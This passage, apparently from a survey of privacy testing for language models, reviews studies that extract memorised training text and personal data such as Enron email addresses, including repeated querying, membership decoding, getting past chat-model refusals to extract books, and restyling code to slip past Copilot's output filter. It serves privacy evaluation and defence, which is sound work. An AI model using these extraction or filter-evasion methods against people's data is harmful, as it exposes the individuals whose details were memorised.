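Twenty candidates are usually enough because the model gives most tokens in a memorised text a high probability. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, and at most nine tokens can differ from the model's first choice. Such a continuation is likely to stay among the top twenty throughout the search. The search can still drop it early, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the risk is zero.

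The method makes a large difference to measured rates. This table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that the team extracted from OLMo 2 32B, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes:

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 per query | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard greedy test found less than a quarter as many passages as the most inclusive test. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 passages from articles written after the model's training, so the extra matches are very unlikely to be guesses.

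Counting only word-for-word copies can miss more passages in larger models. In tests of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, including near-copies added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Four-fifths of those 1,606 could not come out word for word under top-40 sampling. The near-copies typically differed in spelling and punctuation, perhaps because the training data contained several editions.

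Near-verbatim matching can miss errors in personal data. Five edits are enough to change most or all of a phone number, so a passage that is correct except for the number can still count as extracted. A tester should therefore check the number separately and require an exact match.

Allowing errors also adds much less for short items than for long passages. Tiwari and Suh computed the probability of four-token names with one or two tokens wrong, with sampling restricted to the five most probable tokens. For 85% to 95% of the names, this was no higher than the probability of the exact name, because the model continues from the wrong token and rarely returns to the right name. With unrestricted sampling, allowing one wrong token helped for at least 36% of the names in one dataset and 52% in the other.

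### Extracting partly memorised text

When greedy decoding fails to reproduce a suffix, the model may have predicted one token wrongly or most of them. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count the wrong tokens by giving the model the true text up to each point in the suffix and checking whether its top prediction for the next token is correct. If the top prediction is wrong for k of the n tokens, they call the passage a k/n-correction. Greedy decoding extracts passages with k = 0.

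They applied this to 7,000 training passages and Pythia 6.9B, with suffixes of 10 tokens. About 10.5% of the passages had k = 0, and another 19% had only one or two wrong tokens. Chen and Shokri describe all the passages with k above zero, nearly 90% of the total, as partly memorised.

That description is too strong, because a competent model predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen, especially after a prefix of more than 100 tokens. A suffix in which five of the ten tokens are the model's first choice may therefore show only ordinary fluency. At a length of ten tokens, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation in OLMo 2 turned out to be false matches. The count of first choices is better understood as a measure of how many corrections an attacker would need to make.

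Chen and Shokri's method for making those corrections, membership decoding, uses a second, much smaller model as a reference. At each step it takes the 20 tokens that the tested model considers most probable and scores each one as

2P / (1.5R + 0.5)

where P is the token's probability under the tested model and R its probability under the reference model. It then picks the token with the highest score.

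In the earlier example, the tested model gave the rival token a probability of 0.45 and the true token 0.4. Suppose the reference model gives them 0.5 and 0.01. The rival token scores 0.72, because it is a common continuation to which any model would give a high probability. The true token scores 1.55 and is chosen, because a high probability from only the larger, tested model is a sign that the token was in its training data.

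Membership decoding has a low success rate. For Pythia 6.9B, it recovered on average 9.1% of the passages with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. The result for one wrong token doesn't depend on using short suffixes, since a smaller Pythia model recovered 6.6% with 10-token suffixes and 6.0% with 50-token suffixes.

Membership decoding also sometimes replaces the model's first-choice token when that token was correct. It recovered only 87% of the passages that greedy decoding extracts from the same model. A rough count from the published rates suggests that it loses at least as many passages as it gains, so testers would do better to use both methods. Its results show that greedy decoding can miss a passage because of a single wrong token, but sampling and near-verbatim matching have produced much larger gains so far.

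### Estimating how much text nobody has seen yet

The calculations above start from a record the tester already has. With free sampling, a tester who has collected a million memorised sequences would instead like to know how many more would appear if sampling continued indefinitely.

Mark-and-recapture, the fish-counting method from the previous section, gives a poor estimate because it assumes that every sequence is equally likely to turn up. Suppose a model can produce 10,000 memorised sequences. A thousand of them turn up in every run, and each of the other 9,000 has a 1% chance per run. Two runs would each find about 1,090 sequences, with about 1,001 in common. The estimate is then 1,090 × 1,090 ÷ 1,001, or about 1,190. The large overlap makes the search look almost complete, although the two runs together missed nearly nine-tenths of the sequences.

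Good–Turing estimation doesn't need that assumption. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The basic rule is that the chance of the next observation being something new is about

(number of items seen exactly once) / (total number of observations)

If 10,000 memorised outputs include 2,000 sequences that appeared exactly once, the next memorised output has about a 20% chance of being new. The search nearly missed the sequences that appeared only once, so a large number of them suggests that it missed many others.

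This gives the chance for the next output only. To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues ran a simulation that used the estimated probabilities to decide at random whether the next output was new or a repeat, updated the counts, and continued from there. They also smoothed the estimates for rare sequences, which otherwise fluctuate. Their method gave higher and more accurate lower bounds than the other statistical methods they tried.

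The simulation still gave far too low an estimate when the sample was small. It forecast 3.6 million sequences for GPT-Neo 6B, but more than 30 million were later found. The estimate stabilised only after the team had extracted about 500 million memorised examples, counting repeats. For the 2023 version of ChatGPT, they had less than a thousandth of that number. The method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct sequences, but they advised against relying on it. Based on GPT-Neo's curve, they thought hundreds of millions was more likely.

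A sample of a million outputs provides almost no information about sequences that each appear once in a billion. The sample would look much the same whether there were a few thousand of these or a hundred million. Statisticians have estimators that forecast many draws ahead in one step, but these need their own constraints. *UCS* (2026), which uses one to choose examples for prompts, cuts off high counts and adds an offset to keep the forecast stable.

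*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but hasn't yet mentioned. Its estimate of unseen items cannot exceed a certain multiple of the number already seen. For a chat model that had refused every request for personal data, the number seen would be zero, so the estimate of unseen records would also be zero.

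## Asking for a named person's details

Prefix completion requires the exact words that come before a phone number or email address in the training data, and few people outside the developer have them. Someone looking for a particular person is more likely to know the person's name and simply ask. In an instruction probe, the tester likewise asks for a piece of personal data in ordinary words, then checks whether the reply contains the true value. Because a base model only continues text, the tester gives it the request as an unfinished sentence or form.

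### What each request assumes

Instruction probes come in four main forms, which differ in how much the tester already knows.

| Form | What the prompt contains | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Named request | A person's name and the kind of detail wanted | The name |
| Filled template | The name and other details, such as a phone number and street address | Several true facts about the same person |
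| Worked examples | Other people's names with their real email addresses, then the target's name | The name, and true records of other people |
| Generic request | A request for a list of contacts, naming nobody | Nothing |

To score a request about one person, the tester also needs the true answer. A generic request has no single true answer, so the tester has to look up every item in the reply, as in free sampling. The reply to a generic request may also do less harm. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) point out in *ProPILE* that a phone number generated in an unrelated context doesn't show whose it is, whereas the same number in a context tied to its owner is a serious breach.

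If the people in a prompt's worked examples share the target's email domain (the part after the @ sign), the examples give the model part of the answer as well as a format to follow. Testers therefore report results for known and unknown domains separately.

### Recalling an association and continuing a text

Most later probes of this kind derive from *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022), which distinguishes two abilities. A model can continue a text if, given a passage from its training data, it produces the email address that came next. It can recall an association if it produces the same address from a prompt that was written without access to the training data and usually contains the owner's name.

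A model can continue a passage from its training data without being able to link the details in it to a named person. Suppose the training data contains an email signature with a job title, a fax number and then an address. The model may complete the address after that exact fax number without associating the address with the signer's name.

Huang and colleagues tested both abilities on GPT-Neo, using 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They left out addresses at Enron itself, because these followed an obvious pattern based on the name. Each prompt got one answer by greedy decoding. These are the results for the largest model they tested, with 2.7 billion parameters:

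| Prompt | Correct addresses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 285 | 8.80% |
| The name in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |
| The name in an imitation email header | 40 | 1.24% |
| Five worked examples, domain unknown | 19 | 0.59% |
| Five worked examples, domain known | 1,200 | 37.06% |

The imitation header did better than the plain sentence because many Enron emails quote earlier messages, including their headers. A shorter piece of the same header, with the same name in it, produced no correct addresses. If the model had been using the name to recall the address, the length of the header shouldn't have mattered, so Huang and colleagues concluded that it was mostly continuing text it had seen in training. On addresses that weren't in the training data, the header prompt succeeded only 0.19% of the time.

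The 37% looks alarming, but a simple rule that builds an address from a name and a domain scored even higher.

They judged the risk to any particular person to be low because the models were weak at association. They also argued that an attacker who has the text before an address in a public document can simply read the address there. Both points were reasonable for small base models in 2022. However, they warned that larger models might recall much more.

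### Filling in what the tester already knows

ProPILE lets people test a model for their own data. A person puts all but one of their details into a template, and the tool measures how likely the model is to supply the missing one. Kim and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, a base model that Meta released in 2022, using the names, phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses of 10,000 people, taken from the Pile.

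When the template contained a phone number as well as the name, the model produced the exact email address about five times as often. An extra detail more than doubled the rate for phone numbers. Trying several differently worded templates also raised the rates. But the rates were tiny. With a single template, the model gave the right phone number for 5 of the 10,000 people, and a version twice the size gave it for 14.

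Exact matches are too rare to show much, so the team also compared the probability of each person's true phone number with that of someone else's number from the dataset. On average, the true number was more probable, as were true email addresses, street addresses and family relationships. For universities, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

ProPILE may understate what OPT memorised, because OPT was trained on only part of the Pile. According to Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models*, that part doesn't include the Enron emails. If some of the 10,000 people came from sections outside OPT's training data, the test counted them as failed extractions even though there was nothing to extract.

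Zhou and colleagues used OPT as an unexposed control for this reason. They described each Enron email by its sender, recipient, date and content, hid one of these, and prompted the model for it. They excluded emails where the remaining details gave the answer away. Their best single method recovered 9.04% of the hidden details from a model trained on the Pile. It put a tuned prompt, a short sequence of numbers fitted to the model by training, in front of the text. The same procedure recovered almost nothing from OPT and Llama.

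Zhou and colleagues read this as evidence that models do understand associations, which seems to contradict the 2022 result. However, a prompt that includes the content of an email is much closer to the training text than a bare name is, so the model may still be continuing text it has memorised.

ProPILE has two practical drawbacks for people testing their own data. They have to type their phone number and address into the service they are worried about. An ordinary chat window also shows only the reply, so they can look for an exact match but can't measure the probabilities, which were the more sensitive part of the test.

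### The same test on chat models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) applied the Enron prompts to two chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. TrustLLM (2024), a broad trustworthiness benchmark, also reused the Enron prefixes and templates. Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) observe in *PII-Scope* that the privacy sections of both benchmarks cover only a few of the scenarios from the 2022 paper. Because both benchmarks draw on the same Enron material, good results on both are much weaker evidence than good results on two independent tests.

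GPT-3.5 produced up to 5.23% of the email addresses correctly when given the text before them, and GPT-4 up to 3.97%. Both stayed below 1% when given a name and no hint of the domain. With five worked examples, about 20% of the replies had the right local part (the part before the @ sign), but the whole address was almost always wrong.

When the prompt revealed the domain, GPT-4's rate was 18.80% with no worked examples, 31.88% with one and 48.19% with five. The five-example rate is only slightly above what the name-based rule had scored on nearly the same task, so it's weak evidence of memorisation.

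In DecodingTrust, whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 leaked more depended on the prompt. GPT-4 leaked less when the prompt was a passage of training text, but more in most of the tests with a known domain. The paper attributes this to the models often replying that an incomplete passage didn't contain enough information. GPT-3.5 also tended to answer "unknown" or "unavailable" when the request was a complete sentence, yet it gave correct addresses when the wording changed. The weights didn't change between prompts, so the difference in scores can't be due to what the model had stored.

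*LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared six chat models on the Enron emails. The prompts contained the training text that leads up to an address and an instruction to continue it, so the test is prefix completion phrased as a request. Five of the models, including GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, gave between 3.39% and 4.59% of the addresses correctly, while Claude 2.1 gave 0.42%. Changing how randomly the model picked its tokens made little difference, with the smallest Llama 2 staying between 3.4% and 3.9%.

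The team also ran the test on made-up emails in the same format, using Pythia base models of several sizes. Accuracy was zero in most cases, so guessing doesn't explain the Enron results for those models. They didn't run this check on the six chat models.

These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates are now of historical interest, but the Enron probe is still in use. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a method for verifying model behaviour, took its privacy test from DecodingTrust's prompts with five worked examples.

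### How much difference more queries make

The benchmarks above mostly give each model one chance per person. PII-Scope measured what happens when a tester keeps trying.

Nakka and colleagues first had to fix the test data. The 3,333 people in the original Enron set shared only 404 email domains, and the 30 most common domains covered almost 45% of them, so a worked example taken from this set would often accidentally reveal the target's domain. The team kept one person per domain and removed unclear names, which left 308 targets and 64 other people whose records the tester could use.

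The tests used GPT-J 6B, a base model trained on the Pile. Some methods repeated a prompt with random sampling, while others varied its wording, its examples or the text in front of it. A person counted as exposed if at least one reply contained their true address.

| What the tester has | Best single query | Queries per person | Exposed after all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2.6% | 256 | 14.0% |
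| Name, and other people's addresses | 8.1% | 440 | 23.4% |
| Name, and training text that precedes other people's addresses | 8.8% | 768 | 28.9% |
| Training text that precedes the target's own address | 15.6% | 256 | 39.0% |

The most realistic attacker, who knows only a name, succeeded five times as often with 256 queries as with one. This somewhat overstates the benefit of extra queries, because the best name-only template reached 3.9% in the study's separate single-query tests. The gain over that baseline is about 3.6-fold. The best prefix reached 21.5% in the same tests, which makes the gain for prefixes about 1.8-fold.

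The rows also use different numbers of queries, so they don't compare the methods fairly. Still, 256 queries with a name alone came close to one query with the actual training text, which suggests that the model had more associations than a single greedy answer would show. Pythia 6.9B gave similar results, with the name-only rate rising from 2.6% to 10.1%.

The choice of worked examples mattered more than their number. Two well-chosen examples gave a rate of about 7.8%, roughly the same as 32 examples, while other choices did much worse. A benchmark that uses one fixed set of examples gives only one result from this range, so a small difference between two models could easily come from the choice of examples.

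Correctly extracted addresses can also help an attacker extract more. In another experiment, the team added each one to the known records and repeated the process. Average success rates rose from 4–7% in the first round to 8–10.5% after ten. This assumes that the attacker can tell which addresses are correct, perhaps by sending an email.

### One score for very different replies

A chat model can score zero on an instruction probe by refusing every request, saying that it doesn't know, giving the addresses of other real people, or inventing addresses.

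A refusal shows how the model responds to the request but very little about what it has stored. "I don't know" may be accurate, or it may be a phrase the model learned to use for such questions. An invented address is better evidence that the model lacks the data, because the model gave an answer and it was wrong, although another attempt might produce the real address. If the model gives another person's real address, it has leaked training data under the wrong name.

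When Huang and colleagues put names in a plain sentence, the largest GPT-Neo gave a wrong address for 1,636 people and no address for 1,601. Both groups count equally as failures in the published accuracy of 0.03%. GPT-Neo is a base model with no training in refusing, so when it gave no address, it had just continued with other text. In a chat model's results, the missing addresses could be mostly refusals.

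Scores for parts of an address can help to tell these cases apart. In LLM-PBE, the five other models got the domain right roughly 10% to 15% of the time, far more often than the whole address. Claude 2.1 got the domain right only 1.5% of the time. A model that gave an address every time, even without having memorized the right one, would probably match a common domain more often than that, so Claude 2.1 seems mostly to have given no address. Li and colleagues attribute its low score to its safety training. Claude's training data may also not have included these emails, and the score can't show which explanation is right.

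*Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed models, handles this better by reporting how often a model declines to give any address, right or wrong. It then averages the rates for the whole address, the part before the @ and the domain into an overall leakage rate. LLM-PBE averages the same three rates and reports 10.84% for the largest Llama 2, although the model gave only 4.59% of addresses in full. Learning that someone uses a large email provider reveals little, so the rate for whole addresses is the one to compare.

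BEAVER's scoring rule may instead overcount leaks. It records a violation whenever a reply contains any of 3,294 Enron email addresses, whoever the prompt asked about. This catches data about the wrong person, which the usual score misses. But the prompt's worked examples are real addresses too. If they are on the list, a model that repeats one is scored as leaking an address that the tester supplied in the prompt.

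The choice between these rules can reverse a result. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained recent open models on private German hospital records and then tested for patients' and other people's names. They used prefix completion, so their figures aren't rates for instruction probes, but the scoring issue is the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of correct names fell from 13 before this training to 8 after it. When they counted any name from the records, the total rose from 1,781 to 5,469, but the number of distinct names fell from 1,002 to 310, so the retrained model was largely repeating the same few hundred names.

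The matches before training can't be memorised hospital data, because the model hadn't seen the records yet. Many names are common, and some may have appeared in the prompts. Without that earlier measurement, a tester could have reported all 5,469 matches as leaks.

### When another model does the scoring

A program can check an email address by comparing two strings, but a diagnosis or a family relationship is harder to check because a reply may paraphrase it, hint at it or partly conceal it. Testers often give such replies to a second language model and ask whether they disclose personal data. Others use a guard model, trained specifically to flag unsafe text.

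In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these judges' verdicts on 125,000 prompt–response pairs from five models, covering 70 kinds of personal data and 50 people. The judges labelled very different shares of the same replies as disclosures.

Some of the disagreement arose because judges couldn't reliably read encoded text or tell a generally harmful tone from a disclosure. In other cases, the judges understood the reply but differed over what counts as a leak. Some required an explicit disclosure, while others also flagged advice on how to find private information. Judges split in similar ways over fictional stories and partly blacked-out details.

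The large set had no human labels, so the team compared the judges' labels with human labels on 350 replies. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.69% | −0.022 |
| Best guard model | 69.21% | 0.343 |
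| Majority vote of 5 language models | 70.36% | 0.336 |
| Best single language model | 80.34% | 0.599 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, better version | 85.43% | 0.708 |

People labelled 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures. A judge that called every reply a disclosure would have agreed with them 62% of the time, more often than the majority vote of the guard models did. The best language model did much better alone than the majority vote of the language models.

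In PrivacyEvalClaw, the team's own system, a language model can decode text, consult other judges and ask follow-up questions before deciding. The weaker of its two versions, built on a different model, agreed with people 81.07% of the time, less than a percentage point above the best single judge. Even the better version disagreed with people on about one reply in seven, a large error for measuring a leak rate of 1% or 2%.

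Agreement with people also doesn't show that a disclosure is true. The study took its 50 people from the Enron emails, but as far as the team know, the details they asked for weren't in those emails. If a model confidently makes up a person's passport number, the reply can still count as a disclosure, while a score based on exact matches would count it as no leak.

For phone numbers and email addresses, it makes sense to have a program first check whether the reply contains the true value. A judge model can then sort the remaining replies into refusals, claims not to know and wrong answers, with people checking a sample. For a diagnosis, the tester should give the judge both the reply and the true value so that it can compare them.

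### Treating refusal as privacy

Many of these benchmarks reward a model for refusing to answer. Decomposed Trust counts a higher refusal rate as better. LLM-PBE found lower leakage in successive 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and took this as a sign that developers were improving privacy, although the same trend would appear if the models had only learned to refuse more often.

Scores like these rest on the assumption that a model is private about someone's details if it declines to give them. A refusal protects the person from a user who asks once, in that wording, and gives up. Calling the model private is a much stronger claim, because it also covers users who reword the request or keep trying, and people who have the weights. None of these benchmarks checks the refusals against a separate measurement of what the model has memorised.

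## Why chat models can pass both tests while still holding the data

A tester who finds little memorised text in a chat model can conclude that the model has memorised little only if three conditions hold. The model must treat the prompt as a text to continue or a question to answer, it must produce the target if it has memorised it, and its output must reach the tester in a form that the matching rule recognises.

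These assumptions are mostly reasonable for a base model running on the tester's own computer, although greedy decoding misses some passages. All of them can be wrong for a chat service, because the chat format can stop the model from continuing a text, refusal training can make it decline, and an output filter can remove or disguise text the model would have reproduced.

### The chat format

A chat service inserts a user's words into a template before passing them to the model. The template labels the words as the user's message and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model still predicts the next token, but it is continuing the transcript of a conversation.

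The chat format undermines prefix completion. When testing a base model, the prompt ends in the middle of a training passage, so a model that has memorised the passage gives the true next token a high probability. A chat model's prompt ends instead with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the most probable next token is the start of a helpful reply. The tester can ask the model to continue the passage, but then the result also depends on how the model handles the instruction.

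Free sampling has the same problem. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT short fragments of web text and asked it to repeat and continue them. In one published example, the model repeated the fragment, greeted the user and offered to help. That reply doesn't show what the model has memorised.

A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), lists the chat format separately from safety training as a reason why the usual tests work poorly on deployed chatbots. The distinction is useful because the format has nothing to do with privacy and could lower the score of even a chat model that was never trained to refuse.

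### Refusal training

According to Nasr and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some kinds of request, including attempts to extract training data. This training makes refusals more likely, but it doesn't necessarily remove the memorised text from the weights. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about personal data. A refusal hides the link between a person and, say, their home address, but leaves it in the model.

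A refusal can also make it look as if the model hasn't memorised the text. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of people who work at the BBC, it apologised and replied that the user hadn't provided complete information. The team later showed that the model had memorised the passage.

Refusals are common enough to distort a score. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models the openings of 300 passages from the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 refused to continue about 14% of the passages and GPT-4o about 26%. The team got responses for all 300 when it worded the prompts differently. A tester who counted GPT-4o's refusals as failed extractions would record about a quarter of the passages as not memorised without having tested them.

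Some recent evaluations distinguish between these outcomes. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits what commercial assistants reveal from the information they store about a user. It labels a reply as a policy refusal only if the assistant withholds the information explicitly for privacy, safety or policy reasons, not if it merely reports that the information is unavailable. Tests for memorised training data could make the same distinction, although neither kind of reply would show whether the model holds the data.

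### Output filters

Some services check a model's output against known documents before showing it to the user. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) examined such a filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Users could turn on the filter to block suggestions that matched public code, with overlaps of about 150 characters triggering it.

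Copilot didn't complete a famous function when the team started it in its usual form. When they changed the style slightly, Copilot supplied the memorised function in that style, and the filter didn't block it. Some memorised text also got past the filter with unmodified prompts, because the output differed from the original in capitalisation, spacing or small mistakes.

GitHub hadn't published the details of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one and applied it to GPT-Neo:

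1. List every sequence of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the Pile, the model's training data.
2. Before the model outputs a token, check whether that token would complete a listed sequence.
3. If it would, set the token's probability to zero and choose another.

With this filter in place, an exact-match test is useless for frequently repeated text. A 50-token passage contains 41 overlapping ten-token sequences, and the model can't output any that are on the list. Prefix completion would therefore score such passages zero, even if the weights contain them.

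The filter made the outputs less similar to the training text, but some were still close copies, because changing about one token in ten leaves the rest intact. Many of these copies were lists of numbers.

Counting near-copies, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3, recovers some of what a filter hides. When Ippolito and colleagues counted them in unfiltered output, the measured amount of memorised text rose by up to a factor of two. They warn that their similarity threshold could overcount or undercount what a person would recognise as a copy. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of ways to suppress personal data inside models, still cites their work as a warning about surface-level metrics.

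Filters like these can also miss personal data. A phone number is much shorter than 150 characters, and text that appears on only three web pages wouldn't be on a list of sequences that occur ten times. A filter could therefore lower a model's memorisation score without stopping the model from outputting the phone number.

### Testing ChatGPT on text it had memorised

The 2023 ChatGPT experiments show how much memorised text a chat model can hold while scoring close to zero on leakage tests. The models are out of date, so the measured rates are only of historical interest, but the experimental design is still instructive.

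Nasr and colleagues first ran free sampling on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI then offered as ChatGPT. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, 0.02% were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the team's 9-terabyte text collection. Even OPT-1.3B, a small base model, had a higher rate, 0.031%.

ChatGPT had either memorised very little or memorised a lot and rarely output it in conversation. The team doubted the first explanation because larger models usually memorise more and ChatGPT was too capable to be a tiny model. This argument is weak on its own, since free-sampling rates differed more than tenfold even between open models of similar size. Better evidence came from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. Its rate was at least 0.85%, about 40 times ChatGPT's.

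An unusual prompt, which no longer works, made the chat model output memorised training data at about 150 times its normal rate. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal data in 16.9% of them, including one person's email signature with their contact details.

These outputs also gave the team a set of texts that the chat model had certainly memorised, which outsiders rarely have. They took the 1,000 longest, gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the ending. They then gave the same openings to the sibling model.

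| Test | Chat model | Less conversational sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Free sampling: share of output tokens in memorised passages | 0.02% | 0.85% |
| Known strings: ending completed exactly | 3.5% | 75% |
| Known strings: ending completed exactly or nearly | 7.5% | 84% |

The chat model had already output all 1,000 strings, so missing data can't explain its failures. Prefix completion detected 3.5% of them, and a tester would need to correct for that sensitivity before estimating how much the model had memorised. The sibling model's 75% rate suggests that both models learned the text during pre-training and that later training didn't remove it.

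The strings were the longest that one kind of prompt had extracted, so neither percentage estimates a rate for the training data as a whole. The sibling model also differed from the chat model in both interface and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the chat format and how much from refusals.

Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that a similar approach recovered only 23 training examples from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini may have memorised less, or the prompts may have worked less well on it.

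### Comparing instruction-tuned models with their base models

Kassem and colleagues compared open chat models from several families with the base models they came from. Three of the chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, are versions of Meta's first Llama model that other groups had trained to follow instructions. The team gave each model the first third of a training text and compared its output with the rest of the text. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

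By this test, the instruction-tuned models seemed to reproduce less training text than the base model. The team then used another language model to write instructions for each text and improve them over three rounds, favouring instructions that produced more overlap with the text and penalising those that contained too much of it. With these prompts, the instruction-tuned models reproduced more than the base model did with an ordinary prefix. Kassem and colleagues conclude that prefix tests alone would "misleadingly suggest" that instruction-tuned models reveal less training data.

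The size of the effect varied a lot. On passages from books, Alpaca's score rose from 0.131 to 0.221 and Tulu's from 0.172 to 0.233. On general web text, Vicuna's rose only from 0.205 to 0.213.

Some of the overlap is also unrelated to memorisation. In the main experiments, the team wrote the instructions with access to the whole text, including the part the model was supposed to recall, so the prompts could contain cues. On a separate set of book passages, the method scored 0.233 for books in the training data and 0.167 for other books. Most of the score therefore comes from ordinary fluency or cues in the prompt, and only the difference between the two scores points to memorisation.

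The comparison with the base model isn't quite fair either. The instruction-tuned models were scored on the best of about 70 prompts per text, while the base model's main result came from a single prefix. Kassem and colleagues caution that their results don't mean instruction-tuned models are more vulnerable. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a lower prefix score after instruction tuning is poor evidence that the tuning removed anything.

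### How refusals depend on the request

When a test for memorised data extracts nothing, the model may not hold the data. Putting the data in the prompt removes this uncertainty. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) inserted invented personal details into legal and medical documents, gave the documents to a range of models, and made six kinds of request. It counted a leak whenever a reply repeated the targeted details word for word.

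The models leaked the details 93.9% of the time on average when asked to rewrite the document in other words, but only 14.9% of the time when the request was a structured database query. The gap was wider for some models. GPT-5 leaked nothing in response to database queries and 93.4% of the time in response to rewriting requests. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, leaked 0.1% of the time on a redaction task and 99.6% on rewriting. Deniz and colleagues suggest that a rewriting request shows no sign of harmful intent, while a structured query triggers the model's privacy training.

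GPT-5 would have scored perfectly on a test that used only database queries. Across all six kinds of request, no model withheld the details more than 53.9% of the time. GPT-4o withheld them 47.0% of the time, although it had scored 91.1% on an existing benchmark with a fixed set of prompts.

Some of these leaks are debatable, since a user who supplies a medical record and asks for a rewrite already has the details. The rates also don't measure how much any model has memorised. But the models had access to the data every time, so the differences must come from how they handled each kind of request. Whether a model refuses one kind of request therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to another.

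Refusals also vary with the type of data and the operator's instructions. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) tested whether models repeat personal data shown to them in images. GPT-5.2 disclosed every date of birth and 85.7% of phone numbers, but only 2% of credit card numbers.

Adding a protective instruction to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, cut GPT-5.2's overall rate from 38.2% to zero, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at 60.6%. GPT-5.2's weights did not change, so the drop came entirely from the instruction.

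These benchmarks cover much newer models than the ChatGPT experiments, but they measure leakage from context. The tests described next, from 2025, measure leakage of memorised text from commercial chat models.

### Chat models that answer plain requests

Chat models don't always withhold what they have memorised. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on copyrighted books in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book with a plain instruction to continue it exactly. If this worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and their output contained 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, respectively, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

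Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request, so a test that stopped there would have scored both at zero. When the team bypassed the refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and then refused to continue, so the result does not show how much more it had memorised.

This novel is an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and a private person's address appears in far fewer places than a bestseller does. The models are also more than a year old, though the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the team checked again in December 2025.

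Models also answer some plain requests for personal details. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, and told it not to search the internet. It always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. The rate of correct answers may be lower, because a model can give the same wrong address every time.

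In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (2025), researchers trained models on invented biographies, trained them further to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details through chat. Models that had memorised the biographies better word for word didn't necessarily leak more. Details were easier to extract from models that were better at processing knowledge, even if they were smaller, and some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others.

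This fits the earlier distinction between continuing a text and recalling an association. A base model's prefix-completion score can therefore overestimate how much private data people will get from the chat version, and a chat model's score can underestimate how much its weights contain.

### Has the data leaked if ordinary users can't get it?

If a chatbot never gives memorised data to anyone, it's reasonable to ask whether the data matters. One could argue that an address no ordinary user can obtain hasn't leaked and is harmless in the weights. *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a related argument. It defines memorisation as the reproduction of training text, "typically under targeted or adversarial prompting", and warns that rules which overlook such distinctions could hold back useful technology to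 prevent marginal harms.

The objection is partly right, because data that a model has stored but never output hasn't leaked, and refusals do protect people from casual requests. But if memorisation means reproduction, a model that refuses every request has by definition memorised nothing. Testers then can't describe a model that has stored someone's address but refuses to output it. The objection also applies only to people who use the chatbot in the ordinary way.

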